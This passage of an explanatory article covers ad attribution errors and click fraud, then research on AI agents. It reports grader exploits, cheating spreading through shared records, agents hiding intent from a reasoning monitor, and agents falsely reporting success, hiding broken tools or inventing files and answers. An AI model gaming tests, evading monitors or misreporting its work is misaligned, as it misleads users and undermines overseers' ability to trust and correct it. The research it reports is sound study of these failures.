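According to PPC Land, a trade publication that relayed ADWEEK's account of the filing, Purkayastha says Meta used the second method for Shops ads and the first for ordinary ads. He says Meta's data scientists found in early 2024 that this had raised the reported return on Shops ads by 17% to 19%. Some or all of the difference a merchant saw between the two products would have come from the arithmetic. In Meta's internal reports, 70% to 80% of Shops ads beat ordinary ads, above the team's target of 60%. Purkayastha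 says that without shipping and tax, Shops ads did no better than ordinary ads, and the team had missed its target.

He also alleges that Meta subsidized Shops ads in its auctions, by as much as 100% of the bid, so that they appeared more often. This would have distorted the comparison even if Meta had calculated every sale correctly, because ordinary ads received no subsidy.

Meta denies the allegations. Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’* quotes the company as saying it has "full confidence in our performance review processes". This appears to refer to how Meta assesses its staff, and doesn't address whether the sales figures included shipping and tax.

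The tribunal has not ruled on that either. Purkayastha applied for interim relief, a temporary order that would have given him his job back while the case continued. In August 2025 Employment Judge Adkin dismissed the application without written reasons in *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (2025). TipRanks, a financial news site, reported that the judge thought the case could have merit and that a full hearing would follow. The Employment Tribunal's public page for the case, *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Ltd and Others* (2025), lists no later decision. Even a full hearing may deal mostly with why Meta dismissed him, so it might not settle how the company calculated its returns.

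### Fake clicks on real installs

A party can get more credit without changing the count of sales by arranging to be the last to reach the customer before a sale. This produces overattribution, and fraudsters in mobile advertising do it for profit.

A company that wants people to install its app often pays ad networks for each installation. It chooses which network to pay by last-click attribution, which credits the network whose ad the user clicked last, counting only clicks within a set number of days before the installation. This method is weak because the networks and the apps that carry their ads both report the clicks and get paid for the installations.

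In click flooding, a fraudster reports enormous numbers of clicks that nobody made. Suppose he controls a flashlight app on a million phones and reports a click on a shopping app's ad from every one of them. Over the next week, 2,000 of those people install the shopping app because a friend recommended it or they saw it on television. If none of them clicked on a real ad in between, his fake clicks are the last ones before the installations, and he collects $6,000 at $3 an installation.

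Click injection is more precisely timed. The fraudster's app detects when the phone begins installing a new app, then reports a fake click just before the installation finishes. This later click gets the credit instead of a genuine ad click the owner made ten minutes earlier, so an honest network can lose its commission as well.

The installations are real, so an audit of the app's new users would find nothing wrong, but the time between click and installation can reveal the fraud. People who install an app after clicking on its ad usually do so soon afterwards. With flooding, the installations are spread over days because they are unrelated to the clicks. With injection, the click often comes too close to the installation for the phone to have downloaded the app in between.

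### Honey and the influencers' commissions

Honey, the browser extension that PayPal bought in 2020, looks for discount codes while people shop. The case against it also involves last-click attribution, but in this case the shopper and the order are real, and the original referral usually is too.

An influencer who recommends a pair of shoes may post a link to the shop. Clicking the link leaves a cookie, a small file in the shopper's browser, with the influencer's referral code. When the shopper pays, the shop gives a commission to whoever set the last cookie. Honey typically comes in when the shopper is about to check out. According to Net Influencer, a group of influencers suing PayPal claims that Honey replaced their codes with its own at that point.

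Affiliate networks, the companies that run these referral programmes, require the extension to "stand down" and leave the cookie alone if a shopper has arrived through someone else's link. The influencers allege that Honey obeyed this rule for people who looked like testers but took the commission on ordinary shoppers' purchases. PPC Land (2026), drawing on the latest video by the YouTube journalist MegaLag, lists four things the influencers say the extension checked first: the age of the shopper's account, how many cashback points it held, whether the shopper was on a site with special rules, and whether the browser had ever visited an affiliate network's own website. A new account with few points, or a visit to a network's site, suggests a tester.

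The networks have confirmed some of this. In January 2026 Rakuten Advertising removed Honey from its network, Impact.com suspended Honey's account after finding that Honey had broken its policies, and Awin reported that its investigation had "confirmed breaches".

PayPal acknowledges that the code existed but says that it predated the purchase of Honey, that the company had only recently discovered it, and that it appeared to affect less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic. MegaLag disputes the last two points. He had described the mechanism to PayPal in December 2025, nearly a month before the company turned it off. The rules were on Honey's servers, so someone could widen or narrow them without updating the extension, and he says that in 2023 they covered nearly every user. If he is right, the 0.1% figure could be accurate for one period and badly wrong for another.

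The influencers at first struggled to show in court that they had lost anything. In November 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed an earlier version of their complaint. Bloomberg Government's *PayPal’s Honey Sheds Influencers’ Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025) attributes the dismissal to their failure to establish that their contracts with the shops entitled them to the commissions. The Performance Marketing Association's *Key Takeaways from Honey Browser Lawsuit Dismissal* reports that they had also offered a statistical simulation of how likely the losses were, which she did not accept as enough. They came back in January with the contracts, and on June 22, 2026 she let the case go ahead. Mealey's' *Judge Refuses To Dismiss Class Suit Accusing PayPal Of ‘Stealing’ Commissions* (2026) reports that she found their accusations plausible, which is not a finding that they are true. The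 trial is tentatively scheduled for late 2027.

PayPal may have the missing evidence. MegaLag says that Honey logged every decision to stand down or not, along with the link that had brought the shopper to the site. If PayPal kept those logs, the influencers could trace individual commissions instead of estimating them.

The stand-down rule only determines who should get the commission, so a shop could follow it perfectly and still pay commission on sales that would have happened anyway.

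### How the errors came to light

Whoever produced or influenced the figures stood to gain from all of these errors, though often indirectly. Advertisers might spend more if they saw longer viewing times or larger potential audiences, even though Facebook didn't charge by either measure. According to Purkayastha, the people who ran Shops ads also needed the higher figure for those ads to meet their own target.

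Some of these errors may have been accidents, since an engineer can easily divide by the wrong number. The incentive matters more once somebody notices, because correcting the mistake means telling customers that the product is worse than they thought. If the emails in the Potential Reach case mean what the advertisers say, Facebook's executives faced that choice and didn't correct the number. These cases don't show how often platforms miscount, because advertisers rarely sue over a mistake that made their ads look worse than they were.

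Advertisers could do little to check the results. A dashboard shows only an average or total, without the individual views and accounts behind it. Merchants who bought Shops ads were in a better position because they knew what they had charged for shipping and tax. But they couldn't tell which orders Meta was counting, so they couldn't compare its sales figures with their own books.

Most of what outsiders know about these cases came from employees who objected, documents that a lawsuit made public, or a second record that the platform didn't control. Population figures showed that Potential Reach was inflated, and MegaLag could examine the extension on people's own computers. But a second record only reveals errors large enough to contradict it. If 70 of every 100 people in a town use Facebook and the company overstates its audience by 10%, it will report 77. That is still below the population,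 so nobody comparing the two numbers would notice the error.

Routine checks were less effective. The affiliate networks had people testing for violations, but the influencers allege that Honey's software could recognize these testers. The influencers also cite internal emails showing that Rakuten and PayPal had been discussing violations since July 2020, more than five years before Rakuten removed the extension. Rakuten earned money from Honey's sales throughout that time. By May 2026 it had readmitted Honey, after the extension adopted Rakuten's new software for detecting when to stand down.

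## What changes when the party being scored can act on the score?

A shop pays an AI sales agent $10 for every sale that follows one of its messages. The agent can contact 100 people, and the shop has two kinds of customer:

| | Buy if contacted | Buy if not contacted | Sales reported per 100 contacts | Sales caused | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely buyers | 90% | 88% | 90 | 2 | $900 |
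| Undecided customers | 20% | 5% | 20 | 15 | $200 |

The agent earns more than four times as much by contacting the likely buyers as by contacting the undecided customers. But the shop pays $450 for each extra sale among the likely buyers, compared with about $13 among the undecided customers. All 90 sales are real, so the shop's ledger would look normal.

Suppose the agent starts by dividing its messages equally between the two groups. On average it reports 55 sales but causes only 8.5, so it reports about 6.5 times too many. As it learns which messages earn a commission, it sends more of them to the likely buyers. Its reported sales rise from 55 to 90, which the owner sees as a 64% improvement, while the sales it causes fall from 8.5 to 2. Even a careful owner who ran an experiment at the start and divided every later report by 6.5 would now estimate that the agent caused 14 sales, seven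 times the true number.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For each customer,

**chance of buying after contact = chance of buying anyway + effect of the contact**

The shop wants the effect but pays for a proxy, the sum of the effect and the customer's chance of buying anyway. In the example, that chance ranges from 5% to 88%, while the effect ranges only from 2 to 15 points, so the chance of buying anyway almost entirely determines which customers score highest.

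The same thing happens in a large customer base where the gap and the effect are unrelated. Suppose both follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 25 points for the chance of buying anyway and 5 points for the effect. The effect then accounts for this share of any difference in score:

**5² ÷ (5² + 25²) = 25 ÷ 650 ≈ 4%**

If the agent moves to customers who score 26 points higher, it gains on average one point of effect and 25 points of sales that would have happened anyway. The more strongly it selects on the score, the more of those sales it gets credit for. The effect still rises slightly here, but in the shop it falls because likely buyers are also harder to influence, and someone with an 88% chance of buying has only 12 points left to gain.

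### Bidding for people who would buy anyway

Many advertisers hire a company to bid for them in ad auctions and pay it a fixed price for each purchase credited to its ads. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2015) works out how this affects the bids. For example, a regular customer might have a 4% chance of buying if she sees the ad and 3% if she doesn't, while a newcomer's chances are 2% and 0.1%. If the advertiser pays $100 per credited purchase, the usual method multiplies that price by the chance that the customer buys after seeing the ad, so the company bids $4 for the regular customer and $2 for the newcomer.

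If rivals bid $3.50 to show an ad to each person, the company outbids them for the regular customer, paying $3.50 and earning $4 on average. The advertiser would prefer the newcomer, since the ad raises her chance of buying by 1.9 points, compared with 1 point for the regular customer. But the bidding company would then pay $3.50 to earn $2, so it would lose money by doing what its client wants.

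Xu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Yahoo, tested the idea on the company's bidding system. They randomly divided users into three equal groups. The first group saw no ads from the system. For the second, the system bid in the usual way. For the third, it bid according to predicted lift, meaning how much the ad would raise the chance of a purchase or other action. Five advertisers each ran a one-week campaign with equal budgets for the two bidding methods.

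| Advertiser | Actions credited to each bidder | Extra actions from usual bidding | Extra actions from lift bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 | 184 |
| 2 | 80 | 73 | 157 |
| 3 | 240 | 39 | 71 |
| 4 | 200 | 124 | 579 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 |

The lift bidder produced 1.8 to 4.7 times as many extra actions as the other bidder, though for advertiser 3 the difference could easily be chance. Yet both bidders had the same credited count, because they spent the same budget at the same price per credited action. An advertiser who saw only that count could not have told which bidder was better.

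The credited count was also often lower than the number of extra actions. One reason may be that the researchers counted every signal from the tracking code on the advertiser's site, and one customer can trigger the code more than once.

For the same pay, the lift bidder spent between 1% and 38% more on ad space. Xu and colleagues conclude that advertisers should pay according to lift. Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* that this is hard to arrange, because nobody can observe lift directly and the two sides would have to agree on an estimate. They tried a compromise at the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent, with a bidder that favoured people with both a high predicted lift and a high chance of clicking. In one real campaign, it had the lowest cost per extra visit and the highest click rate of the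 versions they tested. A bidding company paid by the click may therefore not have to choose between its own profit and its client's.

Websites that sell ad space face a similar temptation. *Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2016) finds, in a theoretical model, that when advertisers pay the site that showed the last ad before a sale, sites free-ride on one another's ads and target people who would buy anyway. The paper also finds evidence of this targeting in data from a large campaign. Berman recommended to Knowledge at Wharton that advertisers pay for each ad shown instead of each sale. Sites then have no reason to prefer likely buyers, but they do have a reason to show more ads.

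### What the platforms' AI optimizes in 2026

Google's Smart Bidding uses AI to set a bid in every auction, either to get as many conversions as possible or to get the highest total conversion value. A conversion is a purchase or any other action the advertiser tracks. In a clothing shop example from Google's *About Smart Bidding*, the bid may change if a shopper put a product in a shopping cart last week, because she is "more likely to want to buy it soon". She resembles a likely buyer in the table above. An ad might still help by reminding her about the cart, but her chance of buying doesn't measure how much the ad adds.

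The rule for assigning credit also affects what the system buys. According to Google's *About attribution models*, advertisers can choose between last-click attribution and a "data-driven" model, which is the default for most conversions. The choice changes how many conversions each ad gets credit for and how the automated system optimizes its bids. Like the rules in the running shoes example, the data-driven model starts from a sale and distributes the credit, although Google describes it as calculating the "actual contribution" of each ad interaction.

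Google and Amazon have now added conversational agents to these systems. Google's agent, Ask Advisor, can change a campaign's budget or location with the advertiser's approval, and also writes the performance reports. Google suggests asking it "What drove higher conversions?" *Meet Ask Advisor, your new AI-powered collaborator* (2026) promises that the agent "explains exactly what worked".

PPC Land describes a launch screenshot in which the agent reports a 15% lift in sales and credits it to updated product descriptions. The screenshot is promotional, so it isn't evidence about a real campaign, but it shows the kind of answer Google intends the agent to give. To show that the new descriptions caused the increase, the agent would need an estimate of what sales would have been with the old ones.

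Amazon Ads offers a similar agent to a limited group of advertisers. It plans, creates and adjusts campaigns and analyzes the results, and advertisers approve the changes. In September 2026, Amazon also launched a type of campaign in which the advertiser supplies the products, creative material and budget, and Amazon's AI decides how to run it. Shields (2026), in *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos*, reports that the targets for these campaigns include customers who are new to the brand and Amazon's own measure of long-term sales. Aiming for new customers is probably an improvement, since the Facebook experiments found smaller errors for such campaigns, although some new customers may have already decided to buy before seeing an ad.

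Meta has gone furthest towards making the incremental effect the target. According to a company explanation quoted by Social Media Today, its "incremental attribution" setting directs ads towards conversions that a machine-learning model predicts the ads will cause, and reports results on the same basis. AdExchanger reports that the model is trained on thousands of past campaigns, so the advertiser doesn't have to withhold ads from a new control group. Meta says campaigns using the setting average 46% more incremental conversions than ordinary campaigns.

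This is a much better target than the total number of sales, but the prediction is still a proxy. If the model overestimates the effect on certain people, the system will favor them because their scores are highest. How much this matters depends on the size of the model's errors. In the calculation above, only 4% of a difference in score came from a real difference in effect. If the gap had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 25, the share would be half. Only new experiments can show how close Meta's model comes to that level of accuracy.

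An advertiser can also give its budget to a general-purpose language model. Haus' *What is agentic marketing attribution?* describes a test in which such a model was given raw attribution data and proposed moving money into Google's Performance Max because the data showed a 19-fold return there. Haus sells advertising experiments and gives no details of this one, so the test is weak evidence. The company also argues that attribution errors are fairly consistent over time, which would let advertisers measure the error once and then correct for it. That may be true while people are choosing the campaigns. In the shop, the correction failed because the agent's learning changed the size of the error.

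Advertisers could repeat the experiment as the system learns. Google offers such experiments too, and Chen, a product director for ads measurement there, recommends using them to calibrate other models. But Haus says a typical good test lasts seven weeks, while BCG expects future agents to measure, explain and change campaigns within hours. Such a system could change its choice of customers many times before the next result arrived. BCG also reports that when companies start testing rigorously, they typically find that 20% to 40% of their marketing programmes have little effect or a negative one. BCG sells advice on this, so the range may be on the high side.

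### Agents that change the score directly

The ad systems described so far raise their scores by choosing whom to reach, and the sales are genuine. An AI agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the work. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. For example, if a test checks that a program returns 12 for one input, a coding agent can write a line that returns 12 for that input and leave the rest of the program broken.

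Google DeepMind saw this happen in a group of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematics problems. This account comes from *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder that quotes DeepMind's paper. In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader, and the method spread through the agents' shared notes. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked the other 34 problems as solved, so the measured rate of discovery nearly doubled.

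Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating starts and spreads among them. Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated.

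Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% cheated.

Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, but the agents who got the sentence also knew how the scoring worked.

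Vaid found that 94% of agents who could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of that difference is probably a selection effect. The cheats came from live teammates, so the agents who saw one were probably working on problems where cheating was easier or more tempting.

A later experiment avoids this difficulty because Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from no accepted cheats to one raised the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%, which is still a very large effect. For gpt-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the share rose from 9% to 86%.

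Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so this result may not hold for Anthropic's models in general.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method. Changing only the label tests whether permission matters. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Other agents can still see the method even if the system never accepts the cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

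Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating, mostly when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the record showed the cheat as accepted.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents keep cheating on later problems. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. In another experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents and labelled nothing as accepted. The share of agents who cheated on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

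These rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Every task was a programming problem with a deliberately faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Punishing cheating during training can create another proxy. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a second model to detect cheating by reading an agent's written reasoning. When they made this monitor's output part of the training reward and optimized hard, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning, so the monitor was no longer a useful measure.

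### Where agents differ from ads

An agent's effect is often much easier to measure than an ad's because it is larger. The shop would need about 3,800 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point effect on the likely buyers at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 75 in each group for the 15-point effect on the undecided customers. Many agent tasks have even larger effects. If nobody else was going to repair a broken program, the agent that repaired it deserves nearly all the credit. Vaid used 84 agents in most conditions and found effects of 50 points or more, whereas a simple comparison of 1.6 million shoppers in the Yahoo experiment showed no significant effect.

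A company can also copy a software task and run it again with a different agent, an older tool or a human programmer, which an advertiser can't do with a customer. So for many software tasks, a company can get close to observing the missing term in the incremental effect. Agents that sell to customers or answer their questions are the closest to the advertising case, because each customer has only one first conversation, which the company can't rerun.

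Agents may be able to alter the record used to score them. eBay kept its own sales books, and a search engine couldn't add a sale to them, but Vaid's coding agents had a tool for writing files and worked in folders that contained the tests. In advertising, fraudsters who reported fake clicks on app ads also altered a record, but they had to set out to commit fraud. A company can accidentally give an agent access to its own test results by putting them in the folder where the agent works. Even an agent that can't alter the record may claim to have finished work it hasn't done.

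Some agents could exploit a score in both ways. Under Intercom's billing rule, a conversation counts as resolved even if the customer gives up in frustration and leaves. If a company trained a support agent to maximize resolved conversations, the agent could raise the count by favouring easy questions, which customers would often have solved without help, or by giving answers that made customers leave.

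An agent that raises its score by choosing likely buyers needs a different remedy from one that alters the record. A developer can forbid a coding agent to edit its tests, keep the tests where it can't reach them, and check whether it obeyed. A similar rule against targeting likely buyers wouldn't work, because contacting customers is the agent's job and the company needs an experiment to find out which of them would have bought anyway.

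An experiment does not protect against an agent that can change the result. Suppose DeepMind had also given the last 34 mathematics problems to a second group of agents that never found the flaw in the grader, and this group had solved none. Measured by the grader's scores, the cheating group's incremental effect would have been 34 solved problems.

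## How often do AI agents report success they did not achieve?

An agent can mislead its user without tampering with any record, by saying it finished a job when it didn't. Published rates of such false reports range from 3% to more than 90%, partly because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 90 and says it has completed 95. The five false successes are 50% of its failures, 5% of all its runs, and about 5% of its claims of success. The first figure measures how honest the agent is when it fails, but a customer deciding whether to believe a claim of success needs the last one.

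### Claims compared with a database

Advani examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks at an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents ran on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and another language model played the customer. After each run, software compared the final state of the system with the state a correct agent would have left. The agents failed 1,730 times.

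To find out what the agents had claimed, Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" or "all set" counted as a claim of success. "I cannot", or an offer to transfer the customer to a human, counted as an admission of failure. A failed run was a false success if its closing message contained a claim of success and no admission of failure. About a fifth of the failures had both or neither, and Advani classified these as ambiguous.

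| | Runs | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures | As a share of all runs | As a share of success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% | 11% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Advani reports the share of failures in which the agent claimed success, and the last two columns are calculated from the counts. For the airline, agents claimed success in 45% of 393 failures, which is about 177 runs, or 10% of the 1,797. If agents also claimed success every time they succeeded, about one in nine of the airline agents' claims of success was false.

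The telecom figure is much lower, possibly because the simulated customer in those tasks can also act on the system and check its state, so the customer may immediately correct an agent that wrongly says the problem is solved. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only such domain, had only 15 false successes, and differed from the other two domains in other ways.

The phrase search is crude. An agent that issued a refund but forgot to change the customer's address would fail the task, and its true statement about the refund could count as a false report of success. A human reviewer read 200 of the failed runs in full and agreed with the automatic label in 91.5% of them, so such errors are probably too rare to change the overall findings.

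False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason, without checking the database, that the action must have worked.

### Agents that write "success" into a form

Advani's second dataset comes from AppWorld, where coding agents carry out chores in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. Many agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so identifying their claims doesn't require a phrase search. Separate tests check whether the apps ended up in the right state. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success".

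That percentage depends heavily on which runs Advani kept. Advani dropped two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail". The other two produced 3,510 runs, of which 1,042 stopped without writing any status. If those also count as failures, the share of failures reported as successes falls to about 49%. False successes make up about 41% of all 3,510 runs.

About 71% of the "success" entries from these two designs were false. The models were old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) and completed only about one task in six, so few of the entries could be true. An agent that completed more tasks would have a more reliable status field even if it were no more likely to report its failures.

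The share of false success claims was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88% of failures with a status, compared with 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. This suggests that some of the agents that claimed success stopped too soon.

### Can a model judge find the false successes?

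A company with thousands of conversations a day might ask a model judge to read them and pick out the failures. Advani tested this with five judge models and five ways of wording the request, and measured the results by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take one false success and one real success at random. The AUROC is the chance that the judge gives the false one the higher score for failure, with a tie counting as half:

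**AUROC = P(score of false success > score of real success) + ½ P(scores equal)**

On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, the best score on the customer-service runs was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. The same judge scored 0.58 with the message left in, and 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. Advani concludes that the judges mistook confident language for evidence of a completed task.

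Simple text classifiers did better. They count words and pairs of words in a conversation and learn which ones tend to go with false success. They reached about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. This result could be circular, because Advani used phrases in the closing message to define false success, but a classifier that was not given the closing message did almost as well as one given only that message. A more serious limitation is that a classifier trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, reached only about 0.69, so a company would have to label some of its own conversations before using one.

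Advani also reports that if people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, they would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. These two numbers aren't comparable. If precision is the proportion of reviewed runs that turn out to be false successes, then

**share found = share reviewed × precision ÷ share of false successes in the sample**

With 50% precision, the classifier's result implies that about 7% of the runs in its sample were false successes (0.10 × 0.50 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 0.71). With 58% precision, the judge's result implies about 45% in its sample. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of those runs could find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the share of false successes. The classifier still scores higher, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64, but its advantage is smaller than 72% against 13%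 suggests.

The judges' results on the app tasks, where the best AUROC was 0.54, are even harder to interpret. All 200 runs in that test were failures, half with the status "success" and half with "fail". Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was always no, so a perfect judge would have given every run the same score and had an AUROC of 0.5.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better at a related task. Yang and colleagues gave it a coding agent's report, the full record of the agent's work and a guide to common kinds of false claim. It caught 87% of the false claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false. Without the guide, those figures fell to 60% and 79%. Yang and colleagues labeled the claims by reading the same records, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the model's. The task is also easier than Advani's in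 one respect, because the model only has to compare a claim with the record.

### What agents say when a tool is broken

In tau2-bench, agents could usually have completed their tasks. For *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead gave agents running on 11 models a set of 200 tasks they couldn't complete as given, because a tool or file was missing, broken or useless. GPT-5 then judged whether each agent told the user about the problem.

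| What went wrong | Average share that hid it | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 63% | 28%, 98% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76% | 55%, 90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | 54% | 3%, 90% |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | 72% | 30%, 98% |
| The file to download did not exist | 61% | 0%, 83% |

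The figure in the third row counts agents that used the other file without saying so. When they couldn't download a document, some agents wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and analyzed it as if it were real. This happened in 22% of the runs with no download tool and 45% of those where the document didn't exist. Guo and colleagues did not count cases in which the agent or the file gave any hint that the contents were invented.

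These percentages are shares of failures, because the tasks were designed to be impossible to complete as asked. Each model had only 40 tasks of each kind, so a single percentage could easily be off by ten points or more.

Part of the problem was that Guo and colleagues required a fixed answer format for many of the tasks, such as one choice from a list, which left the agents no obvious place to say that the file wouldn't open. When they removed this requirement for three of the models, the rate at which the models hid the failure fell from 88% to 48%, from 95% to 73%, and from 88% to 53%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but they still hid the failure 25% to 50% of the time.

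Sethi and colleagues had more success with a similar idea. In their tests with a rigged tool, 14.1% of answers were dishonest under the ordinary business prompt. When they told the model to begin each answer by stating whether the retrieval was OK or had failed, dishonest answers fell to 0.87%. The instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including a blank or unreadable value, so the model didn't have to work that out. Most of this evidence comes from one model.

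A smaller test shows what can happen with nothing broken. An independent developer ran a browser agent 160 times, with two models each attempting four simple web tasks 20 times. A script checked the page against a condition that the developer had fixed in advance and kept from the agent. In 91 runs the agent failed and reported success, and in none did it report a failure. (Five others ran out of steps before reaching a conclusion.)

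| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Count elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Use controls that change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete all but one | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Both models passed the login task every time, so the overall rate of 57% reflects the choice of tasks more than the behavior of browser agents in general. The models are also small, and nobody else has repeated the test. When the developer deliberately ended the login session halfway through, Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs, much as Sethi and colleagues' model did when its tool returned an error.

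### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports by coding agents on real work for developers, taken from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions. They compared each claim with the record of what the agent did before making it. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 of those reports had three or more such claims.

The 37% is not the share of jobs that failed. A report can contain a dozen claims, and one wrong count of new files is enough to include it in the 37%. An unfinished job can also come with an accurate report. A separate review of 8,600 sessions, some from the same collection, used a model judge and found a rate of about 2%. Both figures are plausible, because this review counted only cases that were blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

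When users objected to a false claim, correcting it typically took three more messages from the user and about six minutes of the agent's time. A tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

The developers in SWE-chat had agreed to publish their sessions and worked on public projects, so the results may not carry over to private company software. Sessions that developers abandoned may also be missing. Yang and colleagues couldn't rerun the programs from old transcripts, so they had to leave some claims undecided. The true share of reports with a false claim could therefore be higher than 37%.

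### Why the report is wrong

An agent may wrongly claim success because it never checked its work, or because it checked against its own misreading of the task. It may also have seen an error and left it out of the summary, or made up a result. Advani's customer-service labels can't distinguish these cases because they are based only on the outcome and the closing message. Distinguishing them requires a record of what the agent did before that message.

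Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files small enough for the models to read in full, and had a record of which files the agents opened. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete reviews (36% of all runs), the agent claimed to have completed the review, and in another 28% (19% of all runs), it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

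Checking more often would not help an agent that has misunderstood its task. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) analyzed 3,600 attempts at 45 difficult programming tasks by agents running on ten recent models. The agents failed at least 2,980 times. In 65% of the failures, the agent had run its own check, seen it pass and declared success. Agents ran a check in 76.4% of successful attempts and 76.8% of failed ones, so the fact that an agent had checked its work was almost no evidence that the work was right.

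In one of Park's examples, the task set a limit on forecast error. The agent correctly confirmed that its table had 2,400 rows, no gaps and sensible values, but never calculated the error. In another, an agent ran a program 100 times to show that it always gave the same output. But every run processed the data in the same order, and changing the order changed the output.

Park's figures also allow a rough estimate of how common the other explanations are. Agents claimed success in 84% of failures, so in about 19% of failures they claimed it without a passing check of their own. Some of these agents presumably ran no check, and others may have ignored one that failed. Park works for Turing, which sells training data and supplied the tasks, and Park chose the hardest of them. The tasks were designed to catch agents that misread the instructions, which probably makes misreading look more common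 than it is elsewhere.

It is harder to tell whether an agent knew about an error and left it out of its report or never noticed it. Guo and colleagues published ten logs in which the agent seems to have noticed. In one, it searched for the dose of a drug, printed "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Ten selected cases can't show how common this is. Invented results are easier to identify when the record contains nothing they could have come from. In one real coding session, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool and received only blank replies. It then invented answers, wrote them up as the user's settled decisions, and saved them in the project for other agents to follow.

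Yang and colleagues come closest to a breakdown for ordinary work. They classified 339 false claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted:

| Kind of false claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Overstated what the work achieved | 69% |
| Misreported an action, a number or the result of a check | 13% |
| Gave a wrong or unproven technical explanation | 12% |
| Credited real work to the wrong file, version or source | 8% |

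A claim could fall under more than one heading. Many of the overstatements came with real edits and passing tests, as in Park's cases. Users are more likely to challenge a feature that doesn't work than a detail they never look at, so the table probably overrepresents broken features. It also doesn't show whether the agent knew the claim was false.

### Do newer models do better?

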